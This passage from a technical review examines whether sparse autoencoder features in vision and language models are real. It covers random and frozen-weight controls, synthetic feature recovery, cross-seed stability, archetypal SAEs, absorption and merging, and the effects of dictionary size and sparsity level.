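The vision experiments fit this distinction only loosely. Blond hair, water backgrounds and written words were known, labeled concepts, and SAE features did better than neurons on the first two. But neurons are a weak baseline, and Peng and colleagues' argument concerns supervised methods. Finding the feature for graffiti on freight cars was closer to discovery, since it took only one image and its circuit. But the seven classes tested came from a list of known problems, so the test doesn't show that the method would find new ones.

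Two results from the previous section count against a strong version of the argument. In the gender task of Bărbălau and colleagues, a direction built from selected SAE features did better than a supervised direction built without an SAE. Arad and colleagues improved steering by filtering features, so some of the poor results with known concepts come from bad feature selection. A simple prompt still worked better, however.

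A researcher can also combine the two approaches by using an SAE to discover a concept, collecting labelled pictures of it, and then computing a supervised direction for the edit. None of the vision studies above tested whether this works better than editing the SAE feature itself.

### Effects and units

When an edit works, it shows that the direction affects the output. Stevens and colleagues go further and conclude that their features capture genuine causal relationships in the model. That is correct for the direction, but it doesn't follow that the model uses the direction as a unit. For a small edit, the output after ablation is approximately

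$$f(h - z_k d_k) \approx f(h) - z_k\, \nabla f(h) \cdot d_k .$$

The effect is zero only if $d_k$ is orthogonal to the gradient $\nabla f(h)$, so nearly every direction has some effect, including arbitrary ones.

An effect that matches a feature's label doesn't show that the layer has that feature. For example, an SAE may learn a "cat on grass" direction, $(-0.32, 0.95)$, although the two-neuron layer has no such feature. Ablating this direction in a picture of a cat on grass lowers both the cat and the grass readout from 0.20 to zero. Amplifying it by 1 raises each readout by 0.32, so both edits have the effect expected from the label.

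*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* offers somewhat more direct evidence by checking whether ablating features in one layer weakens the connected features in later layers. In the supervised transformer, ablation weakened the connected features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. But the residual stream carries each layer's contents to the next, so removing a direction early also removes it later, even if no layer computes anything with it.

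A failed edit is just as hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a feature with a diffuse effect may need other features to be active with it, or that the edit may have been so strong that it pushed the activations too far from what the model normally processes. The vocabulary may also lack a word for what the feature represents. One of their features promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without favoring any one of them, although it seemed to have a single coherent meaning.

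## Tests against synthetic truth and random controls

An edit along the "cat on grass" direction has the effect its label predicts, even though the two-neuron layer has no such feature. Other scores could mislead in the same way, so researchers need to know how well an SAE would score if its features were not real. A null control estimates this by leaving a key part of the SAE, or of the network it describes, at random values. If the control scores as well as a trained SAE, a high score does not show that the trained features are real.

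What a control can rule out depends on which part is random:

| Control | Left random | Still learned |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained SAE | Encoder and decoder | Nothing |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder rows, which decide what each feature responds to | Thresholds and decoder |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | Encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each decoder direction | Encoder and a limited shift of each direction |
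| Random network | The network under study | The whole SAE |

Researchers can also build synthetic activations from known features and count how many of them an SAE finds.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and used them as the true features. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 of these features, with strengths near 1. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and L0, then compared each true feature with the closest decoder direction.

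When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

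The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, which helps explain how reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity and the rarer half for less than 1%, so an SAE can miss that half with almost no loss in reconstruction. Researchers who prefer features that rarely fire are therefore choosing the ones this experiment gives them the least reason to trust.

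The test is harder than some real cases and easier than others. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference on a readout is nearly half the strength of an active feature, so even an encoder that used the true directions would give dozens of inactive features a score above 1. The same calculation gives 0.16 of a feature's strength for 20 active features in CLIP's 768 dimensions, and about 0.8 for the dense vision SAEs with 500 active features. The synthetic features also occur independently, unlike cats and grass in real images. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder.

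A repeat of the test used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. With 20 active features, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder direction was 0.64. The other three designs explained 77–84% of the variance, with average cosine similarities of 0.31–0.44.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reports higher figures on a version of the same benchmark, between 0.56 and 0.79 for almost every trained SAE. But his measure pairs each of an SAE's 4,096 directions with one of the 16,384 true features and leaves out the rest, which the dictionary has no room for. An SAE can therefore have a fairly accurate dictionary and still miss most of the true features.

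### SAEs with frozen parts

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that restrict what the SAE can learn. The frozen decoder has random directions that stay fixed during training, and the frozen encoder has random rows that stay fixed. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its initial direction must stay at or above 0.8.

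The experiments used language models, mainly layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the SAEs had 73,728 features for 2,304 neurons. Besides explained variance, they measured three things:

- **Interpretability.** A language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most. Another copy then uses the description to judge which of 100 new texts activate the feature. The score is its accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.
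- **Probing.** A classifier predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one feature (or five features) that best separates examples with and without it.
- **Causal editing.** A learned mask chooses which coefficients to copy from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is the average of how often the target fact changes (Paris is now in Japan) and how often other facts stay the same (Parisians still speak French).

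The headline scores are 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. They come from whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout, as the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
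|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than these controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the trained SAEs and the controls perform equally well.

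#### How random the baselines are

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary has almost no chance of containing any given feature direction, with a probability below $10^{-315}$. This is the probability of reaching the direction exactly. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\, r + 0.6\, u ,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector orthogonal to $r$. Training can therefore give it a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Among 73,728 random directions in this space, the closest to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09. A soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal, so its success doesn't show that random directions are enough.

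Tightening the constraint tests this objection. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part of each direction has a length of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but one-feature probing scored 0.637 and editing 0.681, not far below their values at 0.8. A decoder that learns little therefore keeps most of the editing score, but the frozen decoder scored only 0.554. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, because it leaves every other fact intact.

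The same floor also weakens the editing results from the other two settings. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than doing nothing. The frozen baselines had little room to score lower, so their similar scores are little evidence about the quality of their features.

The interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train their encoders freely, so they can learn to detect real concepts and then write them back along poor directions. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The decoder baselines still matter for feature editing, because they show that a feature can have an accurate description even when its decoder direction, which an edit uses, is mostly random.

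Ordinary training may also leave decoder directions close to where they began. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder directions had barely moved, and it ended at 0.86. At 10%, many directions still had a cosine similarity near 0.8 with their starting points. The ReLU dictionaries that Chiaburu and colleagues trained on vision models may be a more extreme case, since their largest overlaps looked like those of random directions.

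Frozen versions of TopK also performed nearly as well as the trained version on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues take this to suggest that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. But if the metrics can't detect real features, they can't show that TopK lost its advantage on Gemma.

### The comparison on CLIP

The paper's only experiment on a vision model is much simpler. It compares SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP with SAEs of the same design that have random weights. For features that fire less than 0.1% of the time, it shows ImageNet pictures from four levels of activation, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 have a clearer common theme than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 are ambiguous.

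The comparison has no scores or blind ratings and omits the three frozen baselines, so it can't show how much of the language-model result holds for vision. It does include weaker activations, which a display of only the top pictures would leave out. But the choice of rare features may favour the random SAEs, since a handful of similar pictures can look like a concept by chance.

Olson and colleagues compared SAE features, random vectors and neurons in DINOv2 using an Ontological Coverage score, which measures how well a feature captures a broad category that contains narrower ones. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of 61,440 neurons. At the SAE features' rate, about 60 neurons would have scored that high. This is good evidence that training produces some features that random directions do not. But only about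 one SAE feature in a thousand passed the threshold, and part of the difference could come from sparsity if the random vectors had no sparsity rule.

### SAEs on random networks

A different control trains the whole SAE normally, but on a network with randomised weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in several ways. One version kept the trained word embeddings, and another used the model's weights from before training.

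They trained TopK SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features per SAE. A language model described each feature and then had to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The scores differed more in small models. As a check, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so a repeated word had a different input each time. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

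Random networks seem to preserve the identity of input words. If a word always enters as the same vector, even random layers will turn it into a recognisable pattern, and an SAE can learn a feature that fires on that word. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as it should if the features become more abstract. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

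They offer two explanations for the sparse structure that SAEs find in random networks, and leave open which matters more.

*The structure is already in the data.* If an input is a sparse sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $A$ produces

$$A h = \sum_i f_i\, (A w_i) .$$

The directions change but the strengths $f_i$ do not, so an SAE could recover them from a layer that has learned nothing.

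Heap's group passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU. SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as when the network's inputs really were sparse sums. The network had apparently made unstructured data look sparse.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for vision models. The first explanation should apply to them, since Olshausen and Field found sparse structure in photographs before any network had processed them. An SAE on a random vision transformer might therefore find features for edges, colours or green textures. The shortcut through single words should matter less, because image patches are almost never identical. If so, a random network would be a harder control to beat for a feature such as "blue" or "sand" than for one that responds to both drawings and photographs of dragons.

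### When reconstruction recovers the true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when the best possible SAE would find the true features. They assume the activation vector is $h = Wf$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $f$ holds the strengths. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, independently of the others. Their SAE uses the same weights for encoder and decoder and has no biases or sparsity penalty.

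For certain regular arrangements, such as opposite pairs, they derive that an optimal encoder uses the true directions themselves. The coefficients are then

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f) ,$$

which is the earlier readout, interference included, with negative values set to zero. Perfect directions therefore don't guarantee correct coefficients.

In one example, one neuron encodes only feature 1, while the other encodes features 2 and 3 in opposite directions. With feature strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2 drops from strongest to second strongest, and feature 3 is lost. In another example, three features point 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. For strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

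Some of these losses occur because the activation vector doesn't contain enough information to recover the true strengths that produced it. In the first example, strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same vector as the true ones. Later layers of the network receive only that vector, so they can't distinguish the two cases either.

#### The case of extreme sparsity

Recovery is exact in the limit where $S$ approaches 1, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. In this limit, nearly every input with any active features has only one, and the ReLU removes the negative interference that feature causes. Cui and colleagues also claim that this solution is unique.

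Real image models are far from meeting either condition. If each of 10,000 features were active with probability 1 in 100,000, about 90% of pictures would contain no features and fewer than 1% would contain two or more. Vision SAEs usually have 20 to several hundred features active on each input. The condition on overlaps also limits a layer of $n$ neurons to $2n$ features, because no larger set of directions can avoid positive overlaps. The cat and car directions violate this condition because their overlap is 0.28.

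The claim of uniqueness needs a further restriction. Without a sparsity penalty, a ReLU SAE with two features per neuron can reconstruct every vector perfectly by using one feature for the neuron's positive values and one for its negative values. Rotating all these feature directions together reconstructs the vectors equally well. Reconstruction alone therefore can't identify the true features, and a dictionary this wide needs an extra rule, such as TopK.

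More encouragingly, TopK found 99.9% of the true directions in synthetic data when 20 equally frequent features were active at once, so learning the directions doesn't require extreme sparsity. The theorem sets a stricter standard because it also requires a single encoder pass to return every feature's strength correctly. An encoder that revises its coefficients, such as matching pursuit, may come closer to meeting that standard.

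#### The reweighted loss

Cui and colleagues try to improve recovery by giving the neurons different weights in the reconstruction loss. Let $r = f - z$ be the error in the strengths, so that the error in the activation vector is $Wr$. An ordinary SAE minimises the average of $\|Wr\|^2$, although the goal is a small $\|r\|^2$. The reweighted version minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \|\Gamma W r\|^2 ,$$

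where $\Gamma$ multiplies each neuron's error by a weight. Neurons that seem monosemantic get larger weights, since the polysemantic ones contain more interference.

Reweighting can't fix the first example, where $r = (0, 0.8, 0.8)$ and $\|r\|^2 = 1.28$. The errors in the two opposite features cancel, so $Wr = 0$ and the loss is zero for any choice of weights. Reweighting can only change how the SAE trades off errors that show up in the activations. On synthetic data, it lowered the error in the true strengths when the features were not very sparse.

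The vision test used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The SAE had 16,384 features, and TopK kept 16 active at a time. The researchers used semantic consistency both to weight each neuron and to evaluate each SAE feature. This is the share of the pictures that activate a unit most that belong to their most common class. The reweighted SAE scored higher.

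The loss gives more weight to neurons whose top pictures share a class, and the test scores SAE features on the same property, so the design almost guarantees some improvement. The researchers also trained the ResNet with non-negative contrastive learning, which produces some monosemantic neurons, because ordinary training produces too few for reweighting. Reweighting is therefore hardest to apply where neurons are most polysemantic, which is where researchers most need an SAE. On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised the interpretability score by 3.8 points on average, but this is weak evidence of better recovery because random networks can also produce such scores.

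### What the controls leave standing

The trained SAEs reconstructed activations better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons on Gemma and Llama. In layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE left 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one, and the SAE with a frozen decoder left nearly three times as much as the trained one. Training therefore fits the dictionary to the activations. But the synthetic experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct well with directions that match few of the true features, so good reconstruction isn't enough to show that an SAE has found them.

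The probing result is also less negative than the headline claim. Chanin measured how much each score in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests for language models, varies across reruns on the same SAE. When the probe uses one feature, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable, which is more than the 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the best frozen baseline. With five features, the test is less noisy, and the trained SAE's lead of 0.052 exceeds the threshold of 0.012.

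Probing also did well against synthetic truth. Across 35 SAEs with known features, its scores correlated with dictionary accuracy at 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary could at least partly represent. Two tests based on ablation did badly. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Like the hair-colour and background experiments on CLIP, it ablates the features most associated with a misleading attribute. Those experiments can show that an edit is useful, but a larger improvement needn't mean a more accurate dictionary.

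Some vision scores separate trained SAEs from untrained ones, including the TAPAScore of Klotz and colleagues, which falls to nearly zero without training. A partly frozen baseline, which Klotz and colleagues did not include, is a harder test because the rest of the SAE is still trained. TAPAScore depends only on which features are on, so an SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder might easily score well, and freezing the encoder would be the better control. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes SAEs with random decoders for DINOv2 and SigLIP, but as a control for ablation.

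In a study of ablation in language models, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) warns against relying on a single comparison between a trained SAE and a baseline. The result depends on how the SAEs are trained, so he recommends reporting the range across several training choices.

Small choices in measurement can reverse the result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features with features of similar frequency from a random dictionary. The trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones when measured by the raw change in output, and 1.69 times when that change was divided by the size of the edit. Researchers usually measure a feature's effect at the word where it fires most strongly, and that word differs from one SAE to another. In a vision transformer, the choice of patch could cause the same problem.

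Failing a control doesn't prove that the features are false. If real and random features are equally likely to score 0.9, that score shouldn't change a researcher's opinion either way. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. An average score can also hide a minority of real features. In the synthetic experiment, the SAEs recovered only a few features, mostly the common ones. A feature for water or grass may therefore be real even if most of the rare features in the same dictionary are not, but the dictionary's average score can't show which ones are real.

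## How seed, dictionary size and sparsity level change the features found

If a vision model represents water as a feature, an SAE retrained from a new seed should find that feature again. Many features don't reappear, and the features found also change with dictionary size and L0, the average number of features active per input. Reappearing doesn't prove that the model represents a feature, because using the same training images and sparsity rule can produce the same feature in every run.

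### Matching features across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models with the same data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. SAE features come in no fixed order, so the researchers matched them between two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

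Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

Features found in only one run can still have a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted when it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The feature matched with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated. So a researcher who doesn't find a concept in one dictionary can't conclude that the model lacks it.

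SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that Xiangchen Song and colleagues found the reverse in 2025. Differences in how many features die may explain part of the conflict. Among TopK SAEs, agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or raised $k$, and rose when they trained for longer.

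### Archetypal SAEs

Vision SAEs also learn different features from different seeds. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 from several seeds. After pairing the features between runs as closely as possible, they found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts return and half are new. However, the average would be the same if every feature had a match with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

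Their remedy ties the dictionary to the data. Each decoder direction has to be a weighted average of real activations or, in the practical version, of cluster centres that the k-means algorithm finds among them. If the rows of $C$ are the centres, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda ,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The strict version sets $\Lambda$ to zero, and a relaxed version lets each direction move away from its average by at most a distance $\delta$. Fel and colleagues report that this makes the dictionaries much more stable, and that the relaxed version reconstructs as well as other SAEs.

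Brzozowski and Chung traced much of the stability to the starting point. Their implementation sets $W$ to the identity matrix and uses the same cluster centres in every run, so all runs start with identical dictionaries. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, they also trained an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres. The distance below is one minus the average cosine similarity after the best pairing.

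| SAE on DINOv2 | Distance between two runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary TopK, started at the cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 |

Shared initialization alone gives closer agreement between runs than the archetypal SAE, and better reconstruction. A fixed initialization makes a dictionary reproducible, but this is not evidence that the features belong to the vision model, since publishing the dictionary's weights would also make it reproducible.

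They also gave archetypal SAEs a different random $W$ in each run to test whether the constraint makes separate runs converge. On Pythia, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. The DINOv2 experiment used only pictures of rabbits and didn't include this comparison, so it remains unclear whether the constraint has the same effect in vision models.

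Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement. If the average activation is far from zero, all the cluster centres point partly in its direction. On DINOv2, the average cosine between two centres was 0.30 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation, and about zero afterwards.

### Comparing the effects of matched features

Researchers who edit a model care about a feature's effect as well as its direction. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li therefore ablated a feature in an image encoder, separately ablated its match from an autoencoder trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output.

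Let $\delta$ be the change in the output tokens after the first ablation and $\delta'$ the change after the second. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} ,$$

with both sums taken over the same held-out images. A pair passes if $\epsilon \leq 0.25$, which means that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. A match with no effect at all has an error of 1. A match with the right effect at half the strength has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

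Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Encoder and layer | SAE features | Active per token | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

The result for layer 6 stays low if the bound is 0.5 instead of 0.25, with only 16% of pairs passing. A fourth setting, used to develop the test, was DINOv2 layer 11 with a dictionary of 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. With half as many features at that layer, 70% passed, which is consistent with the better agreement Paulo and Belrose found in smaller dictionaries. All these SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and more data might raise the shares.

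No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. Both controls were weak. Even the closest of 6,144 random directions in a 768-neuron layer typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature, so subtracting it could hardly reproduce the feature's effect. A third control used SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. It was a fairer test because such SAEs can learn the directions in which the layer varies most. One of its 5,120 pairs passed.

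#### Why similar directions act differently

Ablating two features with nearly the same direction has different effects if they fire on different patches. At the edited layer, the error between the two subtracted parts is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' coefficients over all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the features are equally strong, so $r = 1$. With $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the error is 0.20. With $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.7$, it is 0.67.

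The formula also shows that the usual threshold is lenient. A pair with $c = 0.7$ has an error of at least 0.51 at the edited layer, even if both features fire on exactly the same tokens. Many features that count as shared between seeds would therefore fail this test. At DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed.

Computing this error doesn't require running the later layers, and it mispredicted the outcome of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added this comparison after seeing the main results, but found similar results on new images and on a second sample of features. In one pair, the error was 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, so a researcher who checked only the edited layer would have accepted the pair as a match even though the two features affect the output differently.

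Few of the failures occur because the other SAE splits a feature into several parts. When Li replaced the single match with the best weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE, the number of passing pairs at DINOv2 layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345. Of the 640 features sampled in each setting, 50, 211 and 368 (in the order of the table) passed with their matches in all four other SAEs.

### Absorption of a parent concept

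Features that pass in every run may still not be features of the vision model. The five SAEs in each setting use the same images, dictionary size and sparsity penalty, so any features caused by these choices will also recur across runs.

One such effect is *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. Another is *absorption*, in which a broad feature stays off in some cases where its concept applies, because a narrower feature covers them. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a feature for words that start with L may stay off on "lion" when the SAE also has a lion feature. A third is *merging*, also called hedging, in which one feature stands for two concepts that often occur together, as in the "cat on grass" direction.

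An example with a parent and a child concept shows how the sparsity penalty produces absorption. Suppose the directions for "bird" and "gull" are orthogonal unit vectors $b$ and $g$. A picture of a gull has activation $b + g$, because every gull is a bird, and a picture of any other bird has activation $b$. An SAE with the true directions $b$ and $g$ needs two active features for a gull, with coefficients that add up to 2.

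Replacing the gull direction with $(b + g)/\sqrt{2}$ lets the dictionary represent a gull with this one feature, at strength 1.41, and other birds still need only $b$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every picture perfectly, but the new one has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty. The encoder can produce the new coefficients in one pass. The bird feature's encoder row becomes $b - g$, which gives 1 for other birds and 0 for gulls, and the gull feature's row becomes $\sqrt{2}\,g$.

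The feature labelled "bird" fires on every bird except gulls. The pictures that activate it most strongly all show birds, so they don't reveal the gap. Ablating it doesn't change how the model responds to gulls, while ablating the "gull" feature in a picture of a gull also removes the information that it is a bird. Using one feature for gulls instead of two increases sparsity whatever the seed, so the gull feature could pass the output test in every run.

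### The rate-distortion-polysemanticity trade-off

Absorption saves active features without improving the reconstruction. Merging can improve both. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when this happens. They borrow two terms from the theory of data compression: the rate, which is L0, and the distortion, which is the squared reconstruction error. Their measure of polysemanticity is

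$$P = \text{average over features } k \text{ of } \Big( 1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(d_k, v_\ell) \Big) ,$$

where $v_\ell$ are the true concept directions. A feature that matches one concept contributes 0, and an equal mix of two orthogonal concepts contributes 0.5.

Their simplest case has three orthogonal concepts and an SAE with only two features, which can both be active at once. For example, the concepts might be cat, grass and car, where 30% of the pictures show a cat on grass, 10% only grass, 5% only a cat, 40% only a car and 15% none of these. The error for each picture is the number of concepts that the reconstruction misses or wrongly adds.

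| Dictionary | Average squared error | Average active features |
|---|---|---|
| Grass; car | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Cat and grass together; car | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The other two monosemantic dictionaries have a reconstruction error of 0.40, so the merged, polysemantic dictionary is better on both reconstruction and sparsity. A researcher who compared the SAEs on these measures would choose it.

Merging cat with grass gives a lower error than a separate grass feature if more than half of the pictures with grass also contain a cat. The concepts needn't be correlated. If three unrelated concepts each appear in 60% of pictures, giving two of them separate features and leaving out the third gives an error of 0.60, while merging one of the two with the third lowers it to 0.48.

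Mencattini and colleagues also prove that the lowest rate for a given distortion can never fall as the limit on polysemanticity gets stricter. This is true by definition, since a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The example is more informative because it shows that a stricter limit can actually raise the rate. In a synthetic test with 20 concepts in six dimensions, penalising polysemanticity made TopK SAEs reconstruct worse or use more features.

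They then used the theorem to check nine measures of SAE quality on language models. The theorem implies that an SAE with both a lower rate and a lower distortion than another should be at least as polysemantic. The score for how accurately written descriptions predict a feature's activity gave the opposite ordering in 89% of such pairs of TopK SAEs. But the theorem covers only the best SAE for each budget, and a trained SAE may be far from optimal, so a sound measure could also fail this check.

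### Too low or too high an L0

In the three-concept example, the dictionary is too small. If it had a third feature and two features could be active at once, the true dictionary of cat, grass and car would reconstruct everything perfectly.

If the dictionary has three features but only one can be active at a time, cat and grass merge again. For a picture of a cat on grass, the true dictionary can represent only the cat or the grass, which gives an average error of 0.30. A dictionary with the features "cat and grass together", grass and car fails only on pictures of a cat alone, which lowers the error to 0.05. The dictionary has room for every concept but still learns a wrong feature, because the sparsity setting allows fewer active features than some pictures contain.

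If an SAE is allowed too many active features per picture, it can learn features that mix concepts. Suppose each picture shows either a cat or a car, and the SAE may use two features per picture. The directions cat + car, cat − car and car − cat rebuild both pictures exactly. A cat is half the sum of the first two, and a car is half the sum of the first and third. All three features are mixed, but the reconstruction error is zero, just as it is for a dictionary with separate cat and car directions. The reconstruction loss therefore doesn't favor the true features during training.

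In their 2025 paper *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. Reconstruction quality can't be used to find the right L0, because when L0 is too low, the wrong dictionary reconstructs better than the right one.

### Larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a larger dictionary adds real features as well as splitting concepts into finer pieces. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features, and prove that, under further conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common.

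In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas the directions from principal component analysis mostly had no matches. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, some parent features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones.

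This is compatible with the lower agreement between seeds in large dictionaries, because a smaller share of a larger dictionary can still be more features. About 39,000 features are shared on Llama (30%) and about 14,000 on Pythia (42%), although the difference in models makes this comparison rough. A large dictionary may hold a stable set of common features and a growing number that depend on the seed.

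The theory also requires L0 to match the number of atomic features active at once, though simulations by Peng and colleagues suggest some leeway. In the bird example, the absorbed dictionary incurs a lower sparsity penalty than the true one at any size, so enlarging the dictionary alone wouldn't bring back the full bird feature. We also can't infer from results on text that larger vision dictionaries improve in the same way. Klotz and colleagues found that their TAPAScore often fell as their dictionaries grew.

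### Treating patches as independent

The standard loss builds another assumption into SAEs for vision transformers. It sums a separate term for each patch, so shuffling a picture's patch tokens leaves the total unchanged. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that using this loss amounts to assuming that the concepts active in each patch are independent of those in neighbouring patches. This assumption is false for real pictures. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same picture.

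If an SAE has two similar grass features that fit equally well, the ordinary loss is the same whether the SAE uses one on the whole lawn or switches between them from patch to patch. Feature maps are often fragmented as a result, with holes inside the object and different features on neighbouring patches of the same surface.

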